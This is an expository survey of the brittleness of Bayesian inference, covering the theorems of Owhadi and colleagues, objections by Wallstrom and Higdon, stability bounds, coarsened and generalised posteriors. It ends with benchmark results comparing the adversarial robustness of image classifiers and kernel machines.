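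Model b is the same except for a narrow notch around 1/2. For every θ below 0.999, Owhadi and colleagues multiply the density inside the notch by 10⁻⁹ and scale up the rest very slightly so that the total probability is still 1. They leave the density unchanged when θ is 0.999 or more. For every θ, the total variation distance between the two versions is at most about three quarters of the notch's width, so a notch one millionth wide keeps the models less than a millionth apart.

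Now suppose that the measurement is precise enough to fit entirely inside the notch. Bayes' theorem weights each θ by the density it gives to the observation, which leads to these figures:

| | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the evidence from θ below 0.999 | 0.42 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Contribution from θ of 0.999 or more | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Posterior probability that θ is 0.999 or more | 0.000001 | 0.999 |
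| Posterior mean of X | 0.5 | 0.998 |

Values of θ above 0.999 explain the observation very poorly in both models. They have most of the posterior probability in model b because the notch makes every other value explain the observation even worse. A notch that leaves only the values of θ below 0.001 unchanged moves the posterior mean close to 0 instead.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, reproduce the effect with several observations and a common statistical family of curves. For each θ, X has a beta distribution with parameters 20θ and 20(1 − θ), so its mean is θ. The prior on θ is again uniform. They generated four observations with θ = 0.30 and got 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40. The posterior mean of θ is 0.26, a sensible estimate.

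They then cut the density to zero in a tiny interval around each of the four observations, for every θ below 0.99. Those values of θ now have posterior probability zero, so the posterior mean must exceed 0.99. At θ = 0.99, the chance that four observations would all be 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸, but the cuts have ruled out every θ that fits the data better. If the cuts apply to every θ above 0.01 instead, the posterior mean falls below 0.01. Making the intervals narrow enough brings the altered model arbitrarily close to the original in total variation.

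### The theorem about nearby models

The general result concerns a model with a distribution μ(θ) for each parameter value θ and a prior over θ. Let Φ be the quantity of interest, such as the mean of X or the chance that X exceeds a safety limit. The learner has n observations and knows each only to within a resolution δ. An analyst may replace every μ(θ) with another distribution less than α away from it. Let L and U be the lowest and highest posterior values of Φ that the analyst can obtain this way.

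The theorem has one main condition. As δ shrinks, the largest probability that any μ(θ) gives to any interval of radius δ must shrink to zero. Then for every α > 0 there is a resolution δ(α) such that, whenever δ < δ(α),

L ≤ inf Φ and U ≥ sup Φ.

Here inf Φ and sup Φ are the lowest and highest values of Φ among the distributions that the original prior treats as possible. The data no longer narrow the range of answers. This holds for any observations and any n, and δ(α) does not depend on n, so collecting more data at the same resolution does not help. Since Φ can be almost any feature of the distribution, medians and probabilities are as vulnerable as means.

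Normal distributions meet the condition if their spread cannot fall below some minimum. Coin flips do not meet it, because heads has a probability of about one half however finely the result is measured. Owhadi and colleagues describe Bayesian inference as robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, or only finitely many unknowns, such as the centre and spread of the prior.

The theorem holds for both total variation distance and the Prokhorov metric, which stays small when probability moves only a short distance. If one distribution always gives 0.5000 and another always gives 0.5001, their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, but their Prokhorov distance is only 0.0001. The Prokhorov distance is the smallest ε such that, for every set A, the probability of A under one distribution is at most ε more than the probability of landing within ε of A under the other.

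### The theorem about limited knowledge

A second theorem starts from what the analyst knows instead of from a nearby model. The k-th moment of X is the average of Xᵏ. All the moments determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, but any finite number of them leaves infinitely many possibilities. Suppose two analysts agree on a prior for the first k moments but may disagree about everything else. Ψ(μ) denotes the list of the first k moments of a distribution μ, Q is the agreed prior on that list, and Π is the set of all priors on distributions that are consistent with Q.

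The theorem requires the following of Q:

- For almost every list of moments, some distribution with those moments gives arbitrarily little probability to at least one of the observed intervals.
- With positive probability, the list of moments is one for which some distribution gives positive probability to every observed interval and also brings Φ as close as one likes to its maximum.

If both hold, the highest posterior value is

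U(Π | data) = sup Φ,

where the supremum runs over every distribution under consideration. A matching result holds for the lowest value. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, apply this to the mean of X. If Q has a density, then as δ tends to 0 the lowest posterior mean tends to 0 and the highest tends to 1, whatever the number of moments and the number of observations.

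Wallstrom and Higdon give a simple version that fixes only the mean. For each θ up to 0.99, the model puts all its probability on the point θ, so any two different observations rule out every such θ. For θ above 0.99, the model gives a tiny probability to the observed values and moves the main point slightly to keep the mean equal to θ. Only these larger values of θ remain possible, so the posterior mean can be above 0.99 even after a million observations that are all below 0.1.

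### How precise the measurements must be

Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, calculate a resolution that is fine enough for brittleness. They consider one observation and a uniform prior over all possible lists of the first k moments. Before the observation the expected mean of X is 1/2. After it, the highest posterior value satisfies

1 − 4e(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)) ≤ U ≤ 1,

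where e is about 2.718. To guarantee that U is at least 0.9, set the left-hand side equal to 0.9 and solve for δ:

δ = (e/2k) × (0.1/4e)^(2k+1).

| Number of moments k | Resolution δ that guarantees U ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ |

Each extra moment makes the required resolution more than ten thousand times finer. If X is a length of up to one metre, an instrument accurate to a micrometre is just about precise enough for k = 1. For k = 5, the required resolution is about a hundred million times smaller than a proton.

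These figures are sufficient for brittleness but not necessary, and for k = 1 they are far stricter than they need to be. Suppose the learner knows only that X was between 0.1 and 0.9. For every mean q below 0.99, choose the distribution that gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, which never produces a value in that range. For larger q, choose a distribution that gives 0.5 with a small probability and 1 otherwise. The posterior mean is then above 0.99, even with such a crude measurement.

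Owhadi and colleagues think the formula suggests that, at a fixed resolution, brittleness disappears once the analyst knows enough moments. That is plausible, because a prior on all the moments would completely determine the prior on distributions. But the formula gives only a lower limit on U, so U could stay high even if that limit falls.

### Models fitted to data that nobody has seen

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but reject its relevance. Their main objection is that the altered models are fitted to the observations. An analyst who doubts the exact shape of a curve does not seriously consider that it might have gaps exactly where the data will fall. Nobody would know where to put the gaps before seeing the data, and anyone would attribute the positions of the data to chance after seeing them. The set of permitted models is so large that it contains one already fitted to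 each possible data set.

The figures for models a and b support this objection. If the analyst must choose a notch a millionth wide in advance, an observation from model a has about 4 chances in 10 million of falling inside it. If it falls outside, the two models give almost the same answer. If it falls inside, the evidence for model b is about 800,000 times lower than for model a, so a learner who began with equal confidence in both would put almost all the posterior probability on model a and still estimate the mean as 1/2.

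Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis, the search for the lowest and highest posterior values in a class of models, always selects its worst cases after seeing the data. Rejecting a worst case because it depends on the data would therefore mean rejecting the whole procedure. In the longer 2013 paper, they add that it is circular to reject only models that depend on the data "too much". If how much a model depends on the data determines how brittle it is, such a rule removes the brittle cases by definition.

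This is a good defence of the theorem as a result about sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't show that the class of models was a reasonable one to search. Sensitivity analysis is useful when every model in the class could represent someone's honest belief, and the notched models could not. Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, similarly argues that the result has little impact without a clear reason to use the class of priors that agree on k moments, because that class may be too large. He also notes that real measurements always have finite accuracy, so continuous distributions approximate a finite reality, and a paradox that disappears when everything is finite may come from the approximation.

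An analyst can also avoid the charge of circularity by restricting the class without mentioning the data. In a discussion of an update by Owhadi and colleagues, the statistician Christian Hennig asked whether requiring smooth or single-peaked densities would be enough to restore stability, though he did not prove that it would. Either requirement would exclude sudden drops, wherever the observations fell.

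A stricter measure of distance does not solve the problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities, so it is infinite when a model gives zero density to values that the original allows. This excludes Wallstrom and Higdon's cuts but not the notch in model b, because the natural logarithm of a billionfold reduction is only about 21. The divergence of model b from model a is at most about 15 times the notch's width, so it can be made as small as one likes by narrowing the notch.

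Owhadi and Scovel, in *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, defend total variation on practical grounds as a measure of how close two models are. If two models are within 10⁻⁹ of each other in total variation, an analyst would need an impractically large amount of data to tell them apart, whereas nobody can confirm closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence from a finite set of observations. Robustness in the usual statistical sense requires conclusions to vary continuously in total variation, but the standard guarantees that a posterior will converge on the truth use the stronger Kullback–Leibler divergence. Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, still treat this mismatch as an obstacle.

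### Learning and robustness

One could also object that the altered models make the observed data extremely improbable, so Owhadi and colleagues test what happens when such models are banned. They take an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and ask for the probability that a value X drawn from it is at least a. The analyst assumes only that the distribution's mean is m on average under the prior. Before any data arrive, the highest possible probability is m/a. With precise data and no further restriction, it rises to 1.

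They then require every distribution to give the data a probability within a factor α of a fixed reference value. In the limit of fine resolution, the highest posterior answer becomes

U = 1/(1 + (a − m)/(α²m)).

With a = 3/4 and m = 3/8, this simplifies to α²/(1 + α²). The upper value is 0.5 for α = 1, the same as before observing any data. It is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10, regardless of the number of observations.

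The formula comes from applying Bayes' theorem to the worst possible prior. Half of that prior's weight is on distributions in which X is always at least a, and half is on distributions in which X is always below a. The first kind may give the data α times the reference probability, and the second kind 1/α times. The data can therefore multiply the odds on the first kind by α². When α = 2, even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8.

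If α = 1, every distribution gives the data the same probability, so the data cannot change the analyst's mind. The method is then perfectly robust but cannot learn. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness are antagonistic. The conflict is sharper if the tolerance applies to each observation separately. With a factor γ per observation, the upper value after n observations is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). A tolerance of 10% (γ = 1.1) raises it above 0.99 after 25 observations.

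The calculation answers the complaint about absurdly improbable data, because a factor of 2 is not absurd. The main objection still applies, because the worst prior is chosen after the data are seen, and that choice determines which distributions get the favourable factor. The calculation also assumes an analyst who knows only one average. The learner in the coin example learned a great deal from ten flips and still gave a stable answer, because the number of coins and their fairness were almost fixed in advance. The calculation therefore shows a severe conflict between learning and robustness for a very wide class of priors, but not for every use of Bayes' theorem.

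Owhadi and colleagues have another argument that avoids fitting the model to particular observations. Suppose that the true distribution is at least a distance τ from everything that a prior π allows. Let π₁ be a prior concentrated around the truth, and mix in a small share of it:

π′ = (1 − ε)π + επ₁.

π and π′ differ by at most ε in total variation distance. As data accumulate, the posterior from π′ converges to the truth, but the posterior from π always stays at least τ away from it.

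The same thing can happen with coins. Suppose one person is certain that every coin in a bag is fair, and another thinks that one in a million always lands heads. Their priors differ by a millionth. If a coin from the bag then lands heads thirty times in a row, the first person still gives a probability of 0 that it is unfair, while the second gives 0.999. A fair coin has only about a 10⁻⁹ chance of producing thirty heads, so a difference of a millionth is large by comparison. The robustness that Owhadi and colleagues report for finite outcomes likewise holds only for changes that are small relative to the probability of the data.

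Hennig answers that a sensible Bayesian would never give zero probability to a serious possibility. Owhadi and Scovel agree that this solves the problem if the parameters lie in a bounded range and the truth is somewhere in the model. But they reply that for complex systems the truth is usually outside the model, so even a smooth and reasonable-looking prior puts no probability near it. This argument is stronger than the notch example because it applies to mistakes that analysts really make, but it guarantees a large disagreement only when there is a great deal of data.

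Owhadi and colleagues show that closeness in total variation is not enough to justify trusting a Bayesian conclusion, while Wallstrom and Higdon show that the most extreme examples are poor evidence about the errors analysts should expect. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives both sides a practical reason for caution by noting that formal sensitivity analyses of the model are rare. Although few analysts run the procedure that the theorem criticises, most do not formally check whether their conclusions would survive a slightly different model.

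The dispute was never settled. Four months after Wallstrom and Higdon's reply, the statistician Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, wrote that such challenges to Bayesian inference "remain unanswered in my opinion". Later researchers have tended to use "brittle" for a milder and more common problem. Dewaskar (2023), in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data*, for example, calls an inference brittle if a few outliers or a slightly wrong curve can substantially change it. This kind of brittleness doesn't require a notch, and several methods, including coarsened posteriors, aim to reduce it.

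Owhadi and Scovel remark that the instability does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods, and they point to similar results from 1956 and 1988 for other statistical estimators. Those results depend on rare extreme values. If a distribution can include a one-in-a-billion chance of an enormous number, its mean can be almost anything without affecting an ordinary sample. The Bayesian theorems, however, also apply when X is confined to the interval from 0 to 1, where no value can be enormous.

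### Why discontinuity is a better word than chaos

This result differs from chaos, or sensitivity to initial conditions, although some readers call it that because two almost identical starting points lead to opposite outcomes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small difference grows over time. At any fixed time, the outcome still depends continuously on the start, so a sufficiently small error today guarantees a small error in next week's forecast. Brittleness can appear after a single application of Bayes' theorem, and with infinitely precise data, no change to the model is small enough to guarantee a small change in the conclusion.

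A jump of this kind is a discontinuity. Following Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and depends continuously on its inputs. Otherwise the problem is ill-posed, the term Owhadi and Scovel use. Sullivan (2017), in *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*, says that the posterior can depend on the prior "in a highly discontinuous way" in the limit of infinitely fine data. He also proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior varies smoothly with the observations. An inference can therefore be stable under changes to the data but not under changes to the prior.

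The limit matters in practice because, in the theorem, the resolution δ is chosen after the size of the change α, whereas a real instrument has a fixed resolution. At a fixed resolution, if the original model gives the recorded data a positive probability, a small enough change to the model has only a small effect on the answer. For real measurements, the answer therefore depends continuously on the model, although the dependence can be extremely steep.

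The closest thing to chaos in these papers is the calculation with a tolerance for each observation, in which each new observation multiplies the worst-case odds by γ². Owhadi and colleagues also raise the case of a climate model that uses each posterior as the next prior, so that numerical errors might build up from step to step, but they do not calculate how quickly.

### The notch and the adversarial example

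A notch changes the model and an adversarial example changes the input, but a person finds either one by looking at the target and searching for the worst change within a size limit. In both cases, a random change of the same size would almost always be harmless.

The objection that the worst case is chosen after seeing the data is effective against the notch but has little force against adversarial examples. An attacker who submits a doctored photograph has normally seen the original, so it is realistic to let the attack depend on it. A notch requires someone to redesign the model after seeing the data, which a dishonest analyst could do but an honest analyst who settles on a model beforehand could not.

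A model can also be brittle without being erratic. If the observation in the first example moves from 1/2 to a point just outside the notch, the posterior mean under model b falls from 0.998 to about 0.5, while under model a it hardly changes. Model a is brittle only in the sense that it has neighbours like model b. To find out whether an attacker could fool model a by slightly altering an input, one would have to attack model a itself.

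## Conditions under which Bayesian conclusions are stable

If the likelihood stays fixed, a small enough change to the prior can have only a small effect on the posterior. Sprungk (2020), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves this with a Lipschitz bound, which limits the change in an output to a constant multiple of the change in the input. Scale the likelihood so that its largest value is 1, and let Z be the evidence, the average of this likelihood over the prior. Then

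distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors,

where both distances are total variation distances.

The proof starts with the posterior probability of an event A, which is N/Z, where N is the part of Z that comes from explanations in A. Because the likelihood lies between 0 and 1, moving the prior by a distance d changes N and Z by at most d each. Each change moves the ratio by at most d/Z, so the posterior probability changes by at most 2d/Z.

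In the coin example, Z is about 0.0108. If someone thinks the bag holds 100 coins instead of 102, their prior is off by about 0.0002, so their posterior can be off by at most 0.036. It is actually off by 0.0016.

The bound is weaker when Z is small. With Z = 10⁻⁶, changing the prior by a distance of 10⁻⁹ moves the posterior by at most 0.002. Changing it by 10⁻³ gives a limit of 2,000, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The bound helps only if the change to the prior is smaller than Z/2. It cannot be tightened much. Sprungk cites a 1986 result by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that, for a prior with no probability concentrated on single points, a very small change to the prior can move the posterior by up to 1/Z times as much.

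### Why informative data increase sensitivity

Z is roughly the prior probability of the explanations that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. More data, or more precise data, leave fewer such explanations, so Z falls. Suppose a learner has a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, and exactly half of the flips land heads. A second learner uses the same prior but excludes values between 0.4995 and 0.5005, so the two priors are 0.001 apart.

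| Flips | Z | Largest posterior distance allowed by the bound | Actual posterior distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | no limit | 0.68 |

Z falls much faster when there are more unknowns. For ten separate coins, each flipped 100 times with half heads, it is about 10⁻⁹.

This is consistent with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which guarantees under certain conditions that the posterior will concentrate on the truth whatever the prior was. One condition is that the prior must not exclude the truth, and if the coin is fair, the second learner's prior does exclude it. Sprungk points out that, however small the permitted change to the prior, one can remove a small enough region around the truth, and with enough data the two posteriors will then separate completely. The theorem describes what happens under two fixed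 priors as data accumulate, whereas the bound applies to a fixed dataset and covers every prior within a given distance, including priors that exclude the truth.

Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, add lower bounds and conclude from them that sensitivity not only can grow as Z falls but generally will. One exception is a problem with few unknowns, where two smooth priors that both allow the truth normally lead to the same conclusion.

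The disagreement in the last row is also smaller than it looks from the 0.68, because the second posterior is concentrated just outside the deleted interval. Under the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move on average to turn one distribution into the other, the two posteriors are less than 0.001 apart. But Sprungk shows that sensitivity can grow without limit under this distance too, because the change to the prior can be far smaller than the resulting change to the posterior.

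With infinitely many unknowns, even a prior that excludes nothing may lead to the wrong answer. *Brittleness and Robustness of Bayesian Inference* (Sullivan, Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) cites an example Freedman found in the 1960s, in which the data count the failures before the first success. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, but the posterior converges on 3/4.

### Two ways to measure a change in the likelihood

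The notch described in the previous section changes the likelihood but not the prior on θ. Sprungk has a second bound for changes to the likelihood. If neither likelihood exceeds 1, the distance between the posteriors is at most 1/Z times the change in the log-likelihood of the observed data, averaged over the prior. For 99.9% of the values of θ, the notch divides the likelihood of the observation by a billion, which changes the log-likelihood by 20.7 however narrow the notch is. The bound therefore sets no useful limit here and is consistent with brittleness.

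Owhadi and colleagues measure the change by comparing, for each θ, the two distributions over all the data that might have occurred, and then taking the θ with the largest difference. A narrow notch barely affects this measure, because data rarely fall in it. Sprungk shows that Bayesian conclusions are stable again if one instead averages the change in density over θ and then takes the observation with the largest average.

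| Measure of the change | Value | Effect of narrowing the notch |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation between data distributions, worst θ | below 10⁻⁶ | falls to 0 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between data distributions, worst θ | at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | falls to 0 |
| Change in log-likelihood at the observation, averaged over θ | 20.7 | none |
| Change in density, averaged over θ, worst observation | 0.42 | none |

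Both theories use total variation, but they apply it to different objects. Sprungk's first bound compares priors over explanations. If each notched curve counts as a new explanation, the priors of the notched and original models are 0.999 apart in total variation, even though every notched curve is almost identical to its original. Priors that agree on k moments can also be as far apart as two priors can be.

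Whether Bayesian inference counts as stable therefore depends on the choice of distance, and the right choice depends on the errors the analyst expects. Many analysts use a computer simulation to predict measurements, such as water pressure in boreholes, and assume Gaussian noise. If a measurement is r noise standard deviations from its prediction, its log-likelihood is −r²/2 plus a constant. With r = 2, a simulation error of 0.01 standard deviations changes the log-likelihood by only about 0.02. Such an error cannot produce a notch, but a thousand of them in the same direction change the log-likelihood by about 20.

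Even a large change does not affect the posterior if it is the same for every θ, because it cancels when Bayes' theorem divides by the evidence, Z. Sprungk's bound does not account for this cancellation, but Cvetković and Lie's bounds do, by including the change in the logarithm of Z. The notch changes the conclusion only because it does not extend to values of θ above 0.999.

### Why the brittleness authors reject Kullback–Leibler divergence

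Closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence is difficult to test. Owhadi and Scovel also object that assuming a finite divergence means assuming that every event that can happen has nonzero probability under the model, which is a strong assumption when certifying a safety-critical system.

The problem is worst when the unknown is a whole function, such as the permeability of rock at every point underground. Suppose two priors give a function independent normal components, with a standard deviation of 1 in one prior and 1.01 in the other. With 100,000 components, one can almost always tell from the average squared component which prior a function came from, and the total variation distance is about 0.97. With infinitely many components, the distance is 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Sprungk uses the Wasserstein distance for this reason, although his Lipschitz bound for changes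 to the prior then requires a bounded parameter space and a likelihood with limited slope.

Owhadi and colleagues accept that closeness in Kullback–Leibler divergence would give one kind of robustness. But most analysts can only approximate a posterior by random sampling, and would then have to show that the approximation is also close in this divergence, which is a demanding standard. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, also question whether neighbourhoods defined by this divergence are relevant for describing robustness.

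### Small changes in the data

Andrew Stuart's 2010 definition of a well-posed Bayesian problem is stricter than Hadamard's because it requires a Lipschitz bound on how much the posterior changes when the data change. Latz (2019), in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, replaces this bound with ordinary continuity, so the change in the posterior must shrink to zero as the change in the data does. This weaker definition is much easier to satisfy. It holds for any simulation, even one whose code the analyst cannot inspect, if there are finitely many measurements and all of them have Gaussian noise.

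Continuity guarantees that sufficiently precise measurements will give nearly the right posterior, but it gives no rate, so an analyst does not know how precise they must be. Latz considers this limitation tolerable in most applications. His result does not protect against brittleness, because the posterior can still vary continuously with the data when a notch has steep but smooth sides.

### Conditioning on an approximate match

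Bayes' theorem normally uses the probability that the model would produce exactly the recorded data. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose instead that the model produces idealised data and that small errors then corrupt it. They condition on the idealised data being within a distance R of the recorded data, and give R an exponential prior with mean 1/α. They call the result a coarsened posterior.

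This can remove the notch's effect. Suppose the learner requires only a value within 0.01 of the observation. The original model gives this an average probability of about 0.0084, and a notch one millionth wide removes only 1/20,000 of that probability.

If Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the distance, there is a shortcut. Raising the likelihood of n observations to the power α/(α + n) gives approximately the coarsened posterior, so the data never count for more than α observations. Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair, starting from even odds. They want to tolerate errors of about 0.02 in the share of heads, which corresponds to α = 1,250. If errors in the records turn a fair coin's 50% heads into exactly 51%, their formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

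| Flips | Standard posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000005 | 0.96 |

The method can still reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair when the evidence against it is strong. If 56% of flips are heads, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability that the coin is fair is about 0.004 after 100,000 flips.

The drawback is that the coarsened posterior never becomes certain. If the records are perfect and the coin lands heads 51% of the time, no amount of data will show that the coin is biased. The shortcut also removes the protection against notches, because the power for one observation is 0.9992, which leaves a billionfold drop almost intact.

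A single tolerance may not suit all parts of the data. Miller and Dunson fitted a mixture of normal curves to data from two skewed groups. The standard posterior favoured more and more groups as the data grew, while the coarsened one settled on two. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) reports a similar test in which one group is more skewed than the other, and the coarsened posterior splits that group into several. Dewaskar uses total variation as the distance and finds the best-fitting parameters by reweighting the observations, though this yields a single estimate, not a full posterior. In 2017 Sullivan still considered it an open question whether coarsening gives robust inferences in general.

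### Judging robustness before seeing the data

Instead of sensitivity analysis on fixed data, Owhadi and colleagues propose calculating, before any data arrive, the probability that two priors from the chosen class will give answers more than a stated amount apart. The analyst uses the highest such probability across the priors and the distributions that might generate the data. By this measure, a single notch one millionth wide would be almost harmless, because the data would rarely fall in it.

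Owhadi and Scovel's *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) shows that a standard condition for convergence on the truth can also be used to prove a lack of robustness. The condition is that the prior gives positive probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the truth. That probability may be tiny, so a change to the prior that is tiny in total variation can remove it and alter the long-run conclusion.

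Owhadi and colleagues note that rounding the data to a fixed resolution allows one to construct priors that are robust in this sense and converge nearly to the truth. The main difficulty in judging robustness in advance is computation, since Sullivan and colleagues expect it to require solving a very large optimisation problem. The result also describes how the method performs across possible data sets, so it cannot guarantee the conclusion drawn from the observed data.

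### Replacing the log-likelihood

The ordinary posterior is also the distribution over θ that minimises the average loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Jewson reviews generalised posteriors, which change the loss or its weight.

Raising the likelihood to a power w below 1 makes the posterior less confident. For example, accidentally entering every measurement twice squares the likelihood, and w = 1/2 corrects this exactly. The right value is rarely so obvious for real errors. Statisticians have proposed choosing w so that the posterior's intervals contain the target value as often as they should in repeated samples, but a single w usually cannot correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

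Changing the loss addresses a different weakness. Minus the log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so one outlier or notch can dominate the result. The density power divergence gives bounded alternatives, one of which subtracts the density at the observation from half the integral of the squared density. For θ = 0.5, the notch raises this loss by 0.75, compared with 20.7 for minus the log-likelihood, so it reduces the posterior weight by a factor of about 2 instead of a billion. The posterior mean is about 1/2 with or without the notch.

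However, compared with the ordinary posterior, the method uses the data less efficiently when the model is right and estimates a different parameter value when the model is wrong. The scale of the loss also needs calibrating, because doubling the loss narrows the posterior without new evidence. *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) proposes calibrating only the quantity of interest, such as the average effect of a treatment, instead of trying to correctly model everything that produced the data.

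### Safe changes and useful checks

A change to a prior is safest when it multiplies the density by nearly the same factor everywhere. If the new density is within 1% of the old one for every θ, no posterior probability can change by more than about 2% of its value, however small Z is. The same limit applies if the log-likelihood of the observed data changes by at most 0.01 for every θ. Deleting a region or thinning a tail is riskier, even if the prior gave that region very little probability, so an analyst should compare the size of such a change with Z.

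Mixing in a small share ε of some other prior is a common way to test a conclusion. Sprungk quotes an exact formula for the highest posterior probability that an event can then reach:

[(1 − ε)Zp + εM] / [(1 − ε)Z + εM],

where p is the event's original posterior probability and M is the highest likelihood of any explanation in it. Take ε = 0.01, p = 0.05 and M = 1. The highest value is 0.14 if Z = 0.1, but 0.91 if Z = 0.001. If Z = 0.001 and M is also only 0.001, it is just 0.06. The event can gain a lot only if some explanation in it fits the data well compared with the average.

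Jewson notes that removing one outlier or slightly altering a model's tails can greatly change an ordinary posterior, so refitting the model after each change is an easy check. He suggests comparing the models' predictions, since their parameters may not mean the same thing. Owhadi and colleagues recommend posterior predictive checks, in which the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data on features relevant to the question.

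These checks matter because a stable conclusion can still be wrong. A normal model that has learned the correct mean and standard deviation gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to a value at least six standard deviations from the mean. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give up to 1/36, or 14 million times as much. A predictive check would soon expose an error that large. But if the true probability were one in a million, 500 times the model's figure, a sample of 10,000 observations would have about a 99% chance of containing no such value. Owhadi and Scovel are most concerned about fields such as climate modelling and catastrophic risk assessment, where analysts often cannot repeat the experiment or collect more data to test their conclusions.

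## Experiments that attack networks, kernel machines, nearest neighbours and trees

Researchers test whether some kinds of learner are harder to fool than others by training several kinds on the same data and attacking each with the same perturbation budget. Yadav and colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in November 2026. Their main tests use three ten-class datasets of 28-by-28 greyscale images: FashionMNIST (items of clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). Smaller tests use photographs of house numbers (SVHN), pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and three tabular datasets.

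One of the networks is fully connected. The other two, the small LeNet-5 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10, are convolutional, which means they scan the image with learned filters. The kernel machines use either the Gaussian kernel or the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak at each training example instead of the Gaussian's rounded one.

Yadav and colleagues tried 108 combinations of width, depth and training settings for the fully connected networks, and 40 combinations of length scale and regularisation for kernel ridge regression. In each case they kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on held-out data, so any robustness the kernel machines have is a by-product.

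The main attacks were PGD with 100 steps and a version of PGD from AutoAttack that adapts its step size. Yadav and colleagues reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. They left out AutoAttack's other three attacks, so their test is weaker than the usual benchmark.

### Kernel machines against networks

The appendix tables give these accuracies, in per cent, under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 |
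|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.02 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 87.0 | 72.3 | – | – | – |

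The kernel machines are far more robust than the neural networks on FashionMNIST. Laplacian ridge regression is about as accurate as LeNet on clean images, but it classifies two thirds of the attacked images correctly, compared with about a quarter for LeNet and almost none for WideResNet.

On KMNIST, the ranking depends on the budget. At 8/255, both convolutional networks beat all four kernel machines that have figures in the table. At 20/255, the three Laplacian machines beat both networks, but the Gaussian support vector machine is still behind LeNet. On QMNIST, LeNet and Laplacian ridge regression both keep about 96.5% at 8/255, and a clear gap opens only at larger budgets.

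The most striking result is on KMNIST at 40/255, a budget that lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 40 brightness steps. The change is easy to see, but a person could normally still read the character. Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian kernel ridge regression. For the Gaussian support vector machine, Yadav and colleagues report 16.2% in the text but 3.9% in an appendix table. The lower figure is close to the 4.1% of an ordinary LeNet.

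This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks, because Yadav and colleagues trained the two networks to resist changes of up to 16/255 and then attacked them with changes of up to 40/255. Training against the larger changes might have produced a much higher figure.

The result is also a poor guide to kernel machines in general. Gaussian logistic regression and Gaussian ridge regression use the same kernel, but their robust accuracies differ by 61 percentage points, so the difference must come from the loss and the tuning. The researchers searched over four length scales and several learning rates for logistic regression, and over eight length scales and the strength of the penalty for ridge regression.

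The robustness of Gaussian logistic regression also comes with lower clean accuracy. Yadav and colleagues report that kernel logistic regression is less accurate than almost all the other models on unchanged images. On FashionMNIST, the Gaussian version misclassifies 13.0% of clean images, compared with 9.5% for LeNet and 6.4% for WideResNet.

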